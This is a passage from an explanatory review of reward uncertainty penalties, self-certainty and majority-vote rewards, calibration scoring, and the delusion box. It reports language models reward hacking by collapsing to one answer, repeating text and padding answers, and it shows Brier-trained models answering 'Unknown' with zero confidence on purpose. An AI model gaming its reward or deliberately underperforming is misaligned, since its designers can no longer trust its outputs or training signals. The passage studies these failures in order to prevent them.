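The GSM8K result is weaker evidence for pessimism than it appears. The combined method may do well because the penalty identifies scores that are likely to be wrong, or because it acts as a second, better reward model. Either explanation would produce the same accuracies. On a new task, though, the penalty would help wherever the reward model is unreliable if the first explanation is right, but only where familiar-looking answers tend to be correct if it is acting as a second reward model.

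### What happens to good but unusual answers?

After putting the penalty and the reward model's score on a common scale, Yu, Wu and Block found that caution worked best on GSM8K with a weight of 0.8 on the penalty and 0.2 on the score. At those weights, an answer that is one standard deviation more unusual than another needs a score four standard deviations higher to rank above it. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 512 answers is typically only about three standard deviations above the average. An unusual answer is therefore unlikely to be chosen, even if the reward model scores it highly.

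Penalising uncertain rewards does little harm on school maths problems, because each has one correct result and a few standard ways of reaching it. It should do more harm where the best answer is one the model rarely gives, such as an unexpected proof or the correction of a common misconception. None of the three test sets was designed to measure this harm.

Yu, Wu and Block's theory doesn't address this drawback either. They prove that in a simplified linear setting, caution comes close to the best possible choice as N grows, while plain best-of-N falls short by a fixed proportion. The proof assumes that the true reward depends only on features in which typical answers vary, and that the reward model scores those features correctly. Anything unusual about an answer therefore has no effect on its quality and can only make the reward model's score less accurate.

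Other researchers try to keep models from abandoning rare answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that learn from how often they give each answer, which is a way of rewarding a model for its own certainty. It warns that such rewards favour the most common answer even when a rarer line of reasoning is correct, and adds a bonus for rare answers with low uncertainty.

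*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses uncertainty about the reward to make a model's answers more varied. The method treats an uncertain reward as a set of possible reward functions, and trains the policy to spread its choices over the actions that are best under at least one of them. The researchers trained models on maths problems with eight judges, of which only six, three or one were correct. On unseen competition problems, these models were more likely than the comparison models to produce a correct answer in several attempts. This is useful if someone can check the attempts, but a user who gets a single answer and can't check it may still be better off with the typical one.

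### From selection to training

Yu, Wu and Block did not train a language model against their penalty, and there are reasons to expect it to work less well in training. Best-of-N can choose only among answers that the original model already gives with some regularity. Training can make answers common that the original model would almost never have produced, so it can find many more answers with a high score and a mistakenly low penalty. Caution's penalty can be mistakenly low because P sometimes copies unfamiliar answers well. Coste and colleagues' results also suggest a weaker effect in training, since their penalties stopped the fall in best-of-N selection but needed an added KL penalty to do so in training.

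There is also some evidence that selection and training are alike. Gao and colleagues found that the two look similar when plotted against the reward model's own score, though quite different when plotted against KL divergence. PURM improved a trained policy, which shows that a penalty on uncertain rewards can still work after at least a moderate amount of training. But its measure of uncertainty differs from caution's, so its success does not show that caution would work too.

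Training also changes what the right score is, at least for reward models that judge unfinished work. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) considers models that score a half-written solution by the chance that the language model will complete it correctly. It splits the error after further training into two parts:

(score − chance under the old policy) + (chance under the old policy − chance under the new policy).

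The error in the estimated reward has two parts. The first comes from the reward model itself, and more data would reduce it. The second arises because the language model has changed, and it remains even if the reward model was perfect for the old policy. An uncertainty measure fitted to the old policy's answers may not detect this second part.

Caution would face a related difficulty, because it judges how typical an answer is by comparison with the original model. If designers keep P fixed during training, the penalty keeps the language model close to its original behaviour, even in areas where it has since found something better. If they keep retraining P on the model's latest answers, any frequent behaviour comes to count as typical, so the penalty on a successful exploit shrinks as the model uses it more.

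## What happens when a language model is rewarded for being sure of itself?

A language model rewarded for being sure of itself usually becomes more accurate at first, because the answers it is surest of tend to be right. If training continues long enough on enough problems, accuracy falls while the reward keeps rising, and some models end up giving the same answer to every question. This reward is based on the model's confidence in its output, not in a value estimate.

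The case is informative because certainty is the whole reward, as if the weight of an uncertainty penalty had grown without limit. The results don't carry over directly to agents with uncertain value estimates, because training can change a language model's output probabilities, while an offline agent's visit counts are fixed.

### Rewards that need no correct answers

Developers usually train models on maths by comparing their final answers with reference answers, which someone has to supply. To avoid this, researchers have tried two kinds of reward that use only the model's own output:

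- **Agreement.** The model attempts the same problem several times. The most common final answer counts as correct, even if it is wrong. Each attempt that ends in it earns 1, and the others earn 0. Researchers call this majority voting, although the winning answer may have less than half the votes.
- **Certainty.** The reward depends on the probabilities the model assigned to words as it wrote. It can be the probability of the whole answer, or the negative of the average *entropy*, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next word. Another version, *self-certainty*, is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's prediction for the next word.

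None of these rewards compares the model's confidence with the truth, as a scoring rule for stated confidence does.

### Why training amplifies the first preference

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what the agreement reward does to a single problem. Each round of training maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the current model,

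where β sets how strongly the objective resists change. The derivation is short:

1. The best policy for this objective multiplies the probability of each attempt by e^(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Attempts with the majority answer have a reward of 1, so their probability is multiplied by e^(1/β). All other attempts are multiplied by 1.
3. If the majority answer had a share p of the probability, its new share is p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).
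4. The next round starts from the new model and does the same again.

With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e, or about 2.7. Suppose that answer starts at 40%, that a second answer starts at 30%, and that every round reaches its optimum:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| Second answer | 30% | 18% | 8% | 3% |

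The formula has no term for correctness, so the model's accuracy on this problem rises from 40% to 93% if the majority answer is right, but falls from 30% to 3% if the second answer is right.

Real updates go only part of the way to the optimum. He and colleagues prove that the majority share still approaches 100% if the majority answer never changes and each update makes a minimum amount of progress. They checked these conditions on four problems, with 1,024 attempts per update. The majority answer to each problem stayed the same, and its share of the attempts rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to at least 98.5% after 50 updates.

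The result depends on measuring the KL divergence from the latest model. If designers measured it from the original model throughout, the share in the example would stop at 64%. In practice, designers often use a weight too small to have this effect, or none at all. He and colleagues added a KL term with a weight of 0.005, which delayed the decline by only about 40 steps. By the formula above, a weight that small lets the odds grow by a factor of e^200.

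For other rewards that rise with the model's own probability for an answer, the paper only sketches a proof. The sketch doesn't cover self-certainty, because an unlikely answer can also have high self-certainty.

### Early gains, then decline

He and colleagues tested the agreement reward on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, using DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition maths problems. The model made eight attempts at each problem. On three sets of competition problems not used in training, it at first matched or beat a model trained with the correct answers. Then its accuracy fell, while its attempts increasingly agreed with each other.

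The experiments varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL term and the number of attempts per problem, for five different rewards. Almost every setting ended in decline. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems. More attempts per problem give a more reliable majority vote, but they brought the collapse sooner. Runs with 32 attempts collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass. Larger models didn't last longer either, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model stayed stable for longer than the 4-billion-parameter model from the same family.

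To see where the early gains come from, they also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding the average log probability of the words in its answer. The model's most likely answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

The rewards fail in different ways, and the formulas explain most of the differences:

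- **Very short answers.** The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, so every extra word lowers it. If each word has a probability of 0.9, ten words have a probability of 0.35 and a hundred words 0.00003. Models trained on this reward write less and less.
- **Repetition.** An average over words has the opposite flaw. If 100 words of reasoning have an average entropy of 0.5, adding 300 words of perfectly predictable repetition lowers the average to 0.125. Models trained on either of the two entropy-based rewards fill their answers with repeated text.
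- **Slow decline.** Models trained on agreement or self-certainty got worse more gradually. In some runs with self-certainty, the model neither collapsed nor improved much, so the claim that every such method eventually fails is stronger than the evidence for this one.

The first two failures are simple cases of reward hacking, in which the text becomes more predictable but the model is no more likely to be right.

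### INTUITOR

The best results for a certainty reward come from INTUITOR, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training reinforces those with above-average self-certainty. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model after training on 7,500 maths problems.

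| Reward in training | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH500 (harder maths) | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | CRUXEval (predicting what code outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding self-certainty, as INTUITOR does, gave slightly worse results on maths than training on correct answers, but clearly better results on code, which was not part of the training. The trained model had started to write out its reasoning before the code, and Zhao and colleagues think this helped. Random rewards made the same model much worse, so the gains depend on what the reward measures. On a model with 14 billion parameters, INTUITOR slightly outperformed training on correct answers on all four tests.

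Some of the gain comes from learning to answer in the expected form. A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. Before training it had mostly produced repetitive nonsense in the chat format, so its original score was a poor measure of how much maths it knew.

INTUITOR's runs were also short. The main one lasted 58 steps of 128 problems each, or about 7,400 problems, and a longer comparison made two passes through the data. The most stable run by He and colleagues went through more than 60,000 problems before it collapsed. The two setups differ in other ways, but INTUITOR's results may well come from the early period in which such rewards usually help.

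INTUITOR also depends on how training uses the certainty score. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted the network directly to maximise self-certainty, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed. Direct optimisation can change the probabilities in any way that raises the score, whereas INTUITOR uses the score only to rank answers the model has already written.

In another test, the original model scored the certainty of the answers and was not updated during training. After about 100 updates, the trained model was raising its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the latest version of the model did the scoring. Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents reward hacking, at least over the length of their runs.

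They also report failures with the updated scorer. One 7-billion-parameter model improved briefly, then degraded until they lowered the learning rate. Training on incomplete questions can make a model more confident in problem-like text it generates than in any answer. When they rewarded low entropy instead of self-certainty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model soon repeated the same character regardless of the question.

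### One answer to every problem

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the agreement reward to train a maths model with 7 billion parameters, with 32 attempts per problem. At its peak, the model's accuracy on new problems was about double the original model's. On two of the three training sets, peak accuracy matched the best result of training with correct answers. On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply, just as the reward jumped. By the end, the model was writing an almost random string of words followed by nearly the same final answer for every problem.

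That policy earns the highest possible reward because all 32 attempts always agree. But sharpening the model's answers to each problem separately would not produce it, since problems that start with different majority answers should end with different answers.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains how problems can pull each other towards a common answer. In Ding's model there are N problems, each with two possible answers, plus and minus. The log-odds of answering plus on problem i are

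z_i = u_i + λv,

where u_i belongs to that problem alone and v is a general leaning towards plus that all problems share. The number λ sets how strongly the shared leaning affects each problem. With three attempts per problem, training pushes the log-odds by an average of p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of plus.

Suppose the model gives "plus" a probability of 60% on half the problems and 40% on the other half. The pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel out in v. If chance then raises all the log-odds by 0.2, the two groups move to about 65% and 45%, and the pushes become +0.067 and −0.025, which move v further towards plus. If the groups had started at 90% and 10%, the same shift would give pushes of +0.064 and −0.080, which would move v back. A shared leaning reinforces itself when confidence is below about 79% and dies out when it is above that.

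The outcome depends on a race. Each step trains only a few problems, so the time a problem needs to become confident grows in proportion to N. The shared leaning gets a push at every step, however many problems there are. With more problems, it therefore has longer to grow before they become confident enough to resist it. Collapse sets in above roughly

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G),

where δ is the size of the first chance imbalance and G is smaller the more confident the model is at the start. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62%, the threshold was about 540 problems. Halving λ raised it more than fourfold. When every problem started above 79%, no run collapsed.

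This fits what happens in language models. He et al. found that training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. Repetition can't be the cause of the reward hacking, because the model repeated problems more often in the smaller sets. All runs had the same number of steps, so it practised each problem about 150 times in the set of 128 but only about 38 times in the set of 512. Shafayat et al. found that training on only the easiest third of the DAPO dataset greatly delayed the collapse, and a model is usually more confident on easy problems.

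Ding also tested the idea in a small network that compares two sums of three digits. A version built so that no change could push all answers the same way never collapsed, but it did collapse when Ding added a shared push back in. This is good evidence for the cause, but the theory is less good at predicting collapse. Predictions from the network's initial state were on the right side of 50% in 71% of cases, which is no better than always predicting collapse. Most of the errors came from predicting too little collapse.

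The obvious remedy is a bonus for variety across problems. In the small network, this bonus stopped the model from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance. The answers followed some other shared pattern unrelated to the task. Ding did not train a large language model, so it is still unknown whether the same thing happens in one.

### Where it works

The threshold suggests that a model can safely be trained this way on a small set of problems, including the ones it has to answer, which is called *test-time training*. When He and colleagues trained their model on 40 competition problems without the answers, its accuracy rose and stayed up, and it also improved on a different competition. Shafayat and colleagues also saw stable results, with their model coming to give one fixed answer to nearly every test problem. They suspect that once the model's attempts agree on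 every problem in a small set, they all earn the same reward, so training stops changing the model.

Some of these gains are larger than sharpening alone could produce. If training only made the model favor its original majority answer to each problem, the trained model could never beat the original model's majority vote. On the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 50.8% by taking the most common of 1,024 answers to each problem. After test-time training with the agreement reward, its single answers were right 68.1% of the time. So training on some problems must have changed the majority answer on others.

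Rewarding a model for confidence can help even when the training answers are wrong. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always incorrect. Training made the model more confident in those wrong answers, yet its scores on two other competitions went up. They don't establish why, but part of the reason may be that the model learns to finish its answers in the required format, which earlier research suggests explains much of the early gain.

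On larger training sets, developers can stop training before accuracy falls. In Shafayat and colleagues' runs, accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set, and labeling 1% of the training problems with correct answers was enough to find that step. Developers can also take the majority answers from the original model once and keep them fixed, which made training much more stable, with similar accuracy.

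In INTUITOR, by contrast, a fixed scorer caused the reward hacking. The results probably differ because INTUITOR fixed the scorer and not the answers. A fixed certainty scorer gives a score to any text, so the model can search for text that scores too high. A fixed answer can be wrong, but the model can earn the reward only by giving that answer to that problem.

### When the surest answer is wrong

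All of these rewards assume that confident answers are more likely to be correct, and this assumption is weakest on hard problems. Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that on complex reasoning tasks the correct answer is often in the minority.

If correct answers are available, developers can reward certainty only where it helps. The method in *Know When to Explore* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) rewards correct answers and adds a smaller reward for certainty on problems the model usually solves. On problems where more than 40% of the model's attempts fail, it penalises certainty slightly, so that the model keeps trying other approaches. Compared with training on correctness alone, this raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on one competition and 1.3 on another. Always rewarding certainty and always penalising it both did worse.

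A model can also supply a more reliable signal itself if checking an answer is easier than finding it. He and colleagues gave a model puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. They then prompted it to check whether its expression was valid and gave the right result, and used its verdict as the reward. Around step 200, the reward became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checks, but accuracy later recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. The smaller of the two models succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, unless it had first been trained to follow instructions.

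## Can an agent gain by failing predictably?

An agent can gain by failing predictably if its reward is higher for a certain failure than for an uncertain attempt. Language models trained with some badly weighted rewards have learned to answer "Unknown" with zero confidence to questions they could often have got right. Uncertainty here is measured by the model's *stated confidence*, a number it writes after its answer, not by the word probabilities in the previous section.

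### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A model trained only on correctness has no reason to admit doubt. A lucky guess earns 1, and a wrong answer earns 0 whether the model stated a confidence of 5% or 95%. Designers would like the confidence to be *calibrated*, so that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. One way to encourage this is the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence q and the result c (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong):

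reward = −(q − c)².

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 0.6, it loses 0.16 when the answer is right and 0.36 when it is wrong, or 0.24 on average. If it states 0.9, it loses 0.33 on average. No number gives a lower average loss than 0.6, the true probability, and scoring rules with this property are called *proper*.

Some plausible penalties are not proper. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests using the plain gap between stated confidence and outcome instead of its square. If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being correct, the average penalty is then 0.48 for stating 0.6 and only 0.40 for stating 1, so the penalty encourages overconfidence.

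The Brier score has a different flaw because it can reward deliberate failure more than a real attempt. A model that has a 60% chance of success and reports 60% confidence earns −0.24 on average. If it instead writes nonsense and reports a confidence of 0, it earns 0, the highest possible score. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated because it fails as predicted.

### How much weight calibration can carry

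Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer. With a weight k on the calibration part (they use k = 1), the reward is

c − k(q − c)².

If a model's answer is right with probability p and it states p honestly, the Brier part costs p(1 − p) on average, so the model earns

p − kp(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) is also the variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the formula is a mean minus k times a variance. Coste and colleagues applied an uncertainty penalty of the same form to reward models.

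| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Wrong on purpose, confidence 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With k = 1 the formula reduces to p², which is never negative. With a larger k, the agent gains by failing on purpose whenever p is below (k − 1)/k, which is 50% for k = 2 and 80% for k = 5.

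Partial failure can also raise the reward. With k = 2, a model with a 20% chance of being right gets a reward of −0.12. If it instead writes nonsense half the time and states 10% confidence, its reward rises to −0.08. When the chance of being right is below 25%, any small improvement in accuracy lowers the reward. Between 25% and 50%, small improvements raise it, but giving up completely still gives a higher reward.

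Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this: at every stated confidence, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. With the Brier score, this is hardest to satisfy at a confidence of 0, where a right answer earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so k can be at most 1. The log score, another proper rule, gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. Since ln q falls without limit as q approaches 0, no fixed reward for correctness is large enough to meet the condition.

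Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, extend this to schemes in which the reward for being correct can itself depend on the confidence. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. A scheme is safe from what they call *confidence reward hacking* exactly when:

1. f′(q)/(q − 1) equals g′(q)/q at every confidence. This makes the expected reward level off at the honest confidence.
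2. That common ratio is never positive, so f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases.
3. At the lowest confidence, f is at least as large as g. By condition 2, the same is then true at every higher confidence.

For the Brier scheme, the ratio is −2k everywhere, so only the third condition can fail. A reward for correctness alone also passes because it never rewards a wrong answer, but it gives the model no reason to state its confidence honestly.

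### What trained models did

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions paired with short texts for answering them. They removed some of the necessary texts so that the model would often be unsure. With k = 1, accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for training on correctness alone. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03.

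They also trained an already accurate model with the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. However, when the reward combined correctness with calibration, they showed the exploit only in a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from five options and could either predict the next draw or answer −1 to decline. With correctness plus the log score, it answered −1 almost every time. On HotpotQA, the same reward gave 59.5% accuracy and no sign of the exploit.

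Tan and colleagues then found it on practical datasets. They trained their main model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, on two sets of maths problems, on ordinary HotpotQA, and on a version of HotpotQA with two texts removed per question. In the easy third of that version, both removed texts were irrelevant; in the medium third, one was relevant; and in the hard third, both were relevant, so the model had to rely on memory. Declining to answer counted as wrong. The table gives percentage accuracy after training.

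| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | Texts removed: easy | medium | hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4 | 42.4 | 65.7 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness + Brier, k = 1 | 66.8 | 40.6 | 65.0 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness + Brier, k = 2 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 65.1 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness + log, weight 1 | 63.4 | 0.0 | 64.7 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
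| Correctness + log, weight 0.19 | 66.6 | 43.3 | 65.4 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 |

Where texts are missing, the model with k = 2 loses about a sixth of its correct answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones. This fits the theory, since more of the hard questions fall below the 50% threshold. The log score with weight 1 has a threshold of about 65% and does more damage. With weight 0.19, the model would gain by failing only at confidences lower than it could state, and the exploit disappears.

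The theory is worse at predicting where the exploit appears. On DeepMath, k = 2 destroyed accuracy completely, even on the easiest third of the problems, where the model otherwise solved about half. On BigMath it did no visible harm, even on the hardest third, where accuracy was about 32% and giving up should often have been the better strategy. Starting accuracy may matter, since the model solved only 16% of the DeepMath problems before reinforcement learning, so most attempts began far below the threshold. But it solved only 25% of the BigMath problems at that stage, so starting accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

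Tan and colleagues illustrate the exploit with three questions from the last training step of the run with k = 2 and missing texts, each answered eight times. The model answered the first question every time, with a confidence of 60 or 70%. It gave up on the second six times out of eight and on the third every time, with answers such as "Unknown" or "Not provided" and a confidence of 0. All the real attempts had a stated confidence above 50%, as the formula predicts. The model can fail "on purpose" without reasoning about its reward, since training reinforces whichever answers score well.

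The exploit is easy to miss because it improves the calibration figures. On the questions with missing texts, the model trained with the log score at weight 1 had an average Brier penalty of 0.04, compared with 0.20 for the model trained with k = 1, but it was right only 9.5% of the time, compared with 41.7%. Accuracy can also rise during training while the exploit spreads. A second model, Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters, went from 31.5% before training to 37.0% with k = 2, whereas training on correctness alone reached 43.7%.

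### When is giving up a fault?

Many users would prefer "Unknown" to a guess if the necessary texts are missing. To measure how often models gave up, Tan and colleagues had another language model judge the answers of Qwen 3 and of a small Gemma 4 model. These are the percentages for the hard questions:

| Reward | Qwen 3: gave up | Qwen 3: right | Gemma 4: gave up | Gemma 4: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
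| Before training | 26.6 | 11.4 | 41.7 | 9.3 |
| Correctness only | 6.0 | 21.3 | 0.3 | 16.9 |
| Correctness + Brier, k = 1 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 3.3 | 21.0 |
| Correctness + Brier, k = 2 | 52.6 | 13.8 | 67.3 | 6.7 |
| Correctness + log, weight 1 | 66.4 | 10.5 | 9.1 | 18.1 |

A second judge model counted more refusals but ranked the rewards in the same order. Both models already gave up often before training, and training with k = 2 made them give up much more often. Gemma barely exploited the log score, although in theory it had more to gain from doing so than with k = 2. On DeepMath, Qwen 3 gave up on less than 1% of problems under either of these rewards, probably because it solved most of them and so had little to gain from giving up.

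Even with k = 1, Qwen 3 gave up about four times as often as it did after training on correctness alone, probably because the incentive to try is very weak when success is unlikely. An attempt with a 10% chance of success earns an average reward of 0.10 if only correctness counts, but 0.01 with k = 1. Giving up earns zero in both cases, so training with k = 1 probably does little to reduce the model's existing tendency to give up.

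A scheme can also meet all three conditions and still hurt accuracy. One such scheme gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, which penalises confident mistakes very heavily. Qwen 2.5 trained with it solved 26.4% of the DeepMath problems, compared with 42.4% when rewarded for correctness alone. Tan and colleagues suggest that such schemes favour low-confidence answers early in training. These are less often right, which leaves the model fewer correct answers to learn from. The conditions cover only which behaviour gets the most reward in the end, not how quickly training finds it.

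Designers who want a model to decline questions it is unsure about can set the threshold explicitly. Tan and colleagues describe a quiz rule from Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%. With k = 2, the reward sets a similar threshold at 50%, but the designer may not have intended one.

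### Choosing what to observe

An agent that can control its own inputs can become predictable without failing at a task. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's sensors. The box initially passes observations through unchanged, but at each step the agent can give it a program that turns the real observation into any other.

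One of the agents they consider is *prediction-seeking*. It earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise, so it is concerned with surprise and not with value. They argue that it will use the box:

1. The agent starts with a probability for every possible world. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the probability that remains, so learning a world with a prior probability of ρ takes about log₂(1/ρ) mistakes.
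2. The real world is complicated and has a tiny prior probability. If that is 2^−1000, learning it takes about 1,000 mistakes.
3. "The world contains a delusion box" covers many possible worlds at once and is much more probable. If its prior probability is 1 in 1,000, learning it takes about 10 mistakes.
4. The agent therefore learns about the box long before it understands the world. It can then program the box to show the same thing forever and never make another mistake.

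This is the dark room again, except that the agent doesn't have to go anywhere. The prediction-seeking agent has to use the box to replace all of its observations, so it can no longer see the world. An ordinary reward-maximising agent would use the box too, but it would replace only its reward signal and could still see everything else. If something in the world could alter the prediction-seeking agent's program, the agent would face a dilemma, because watching for the danger would mean making prediction errors.

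Ring and Orseau contrast it with a *knowledge-seeking* agent, which tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. The box doesn't help with that, because the agent learns nothing about the outside world from an observation it wrote itself. They conclude that only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers intended. All of these agents are idealisations that no computer could run, and Ring and Orseau argue informally more often than they give proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows the true world.

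Language models have something like a small delusion box, because every word they write becomes part of their next input. When rewarded for low entropy, the models in the previous section that filled their answers with repeated text were making their own input easier to predict. *A case for LLMs as self predictors* argues more generally that one can interpret a language model's outputs as actions that reduce its prediction error, though it offers this as a perspective, not a measurement.

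An uncertainty penalty on value estimates gives a weaker motive to use the box. Pessimism should also keep an offline agent away from the box if its training data contain no examples of the box being used. That protection disappears if the agent keeps learning and uses the box a few times. If the penalty shrinks as observations become more familiar, a constant image will soon have the smallest penalty, and the box can show a high reward along with it. No experiment seems to have tested this.

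### What makes a penalty hard to game

An outside check on correctness stops a model from earning reward by becoming surer of a wrong answer, which is how training on self-certainty fails. The Brier score uses such a check, but models trained on it alone still collapsed. It rewards confidence that matches accuracy, and a model can achieve that match by lowering its accuracy. Designers therefore also need to make sure that a right answer never earns less reward than a wrong one.

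The check also requires known answers, which open-ended tasks usually lack. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* suggests that agreement among a model's own attempts, or among an ensemble, might replace them. Using the model's own attempts could make things worse, because a model that always answers "Unknown" would have perfect agreement, and its refusal would count as correct. Agreement among an ensemble is a better test only if its members don't share the same errors.

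A designer can guard against the delusion box by scoring the state of the world that the agent's model infers, instead of what its sensors show. The agent then gains nothing by covering a camera, because its model predicts that the world behind the cover will stay the same. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this approach. It acknowledges that the approach needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler and more serious problems anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This is a fair reply if the model is good almost everywhere, but it is less reassuring for an agent with an uncertainty penalty, since designers add the penalty because they expect the model to be wrong in places.

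An uncertainty estimator that the agent cannot influence, such as the visit counts in offline learning, also seems a natural choice. But freezing an estimator is not enough if the agent can search for inputs on which the estimator is wrong, as INTUITOR's model did with a fixed scorer.

Damani and colleagues tested a stricter separation. They again trained an accurate model with the Brier score alone, but applied that reward only to the part of the output where the model discusses and states its confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% instead of falling to zero, and the average calibration gap was 0.08. In another test, they left the answering model unchanged and trained a second network to judge its answers, which kept accuracy at 63.0% with a gap of 0.07. In both cases, the calibration reward can't make the answers worse because it doesn't affect them.

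This works when the aim is an honest report of confidence. It does not work when the uncertainty penalty is supposed to change what the agent does, such as keeping a robot out of an unfamiliar alley. To do that, the penalty has to affect the robot's actions, and the robot may then also lower the penalty by failing in a predictable way.

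## Is an uncertainty penalty a way of limiting side effects?

An uncertainty penalty prevents some side effects, mainly those unfamiliar to the agent. A *side effect* is a change that the task didn't call for, such as a vase broken on the way to a goal. Designers can target such changes directly with *impact regularisation*, which penalises an agent for changing its environment, or what it could achieve there, relative to a *baseline* such as doing nothing. The two penalties treat familiar damage and harmless novelty differently. In this section, the uncertainty is epistemic uncertainty about the *reward*, meaning that the agent doesn't know what its designers would think of an outcome.

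### The stated reward as evidence

Designers write a reward with certain situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Its designer expects only dirt and grass, so the reward doesn't penalise lava. A robot that takes this reward literally may drive through lava.

Their robot instead treats the stated reward as evidence about the intended one:

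1. The reward of a path is w·φ, where φ counts the squares of each terrain on the path and w contains a weight for each terrain.
2. The designer is more likely to state a reward w̃ if it leads to good behaviour in the *training* environment, judged by the intended weights w. The probability is proportional to exp(β w·φ̃), where φ̃ is the average terrain count of a robot that follows w̃ there. A larger β means a more skilful designer.
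3. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the intended weights:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the belief before seeing the stated reward, and Z(w) is the sum of the exponential term over all the rewards the designer could have stated.

If the training environment has no lava, the lava count in φ̃ is zero whatever reward the designer states. The lava weight then affects neither the exponential nor Z(w), so the robot learns nothing about lava from the stated reward.

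If the robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and 10, maximising expected reward still takes it through the lava, because the average weight is 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add pessimism. They sample possible weights and score each square on a path by the lowest reward any of them gives, so lava counts as −10.

The method was tested in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps had 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The experiments measured how often the robot entered lava. When the robot could recognise each terrain, the method reliably kept it out of the lava. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers per square and no signal for lava. The designer fitted a reward to 1,000 samples of the expected terrain, with intended values of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The cautious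 robot still avoided the lava. Both it and a robot that took the reward literally did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

The pessimism would also keep the robot away from good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava.

### Caution needs a reference point

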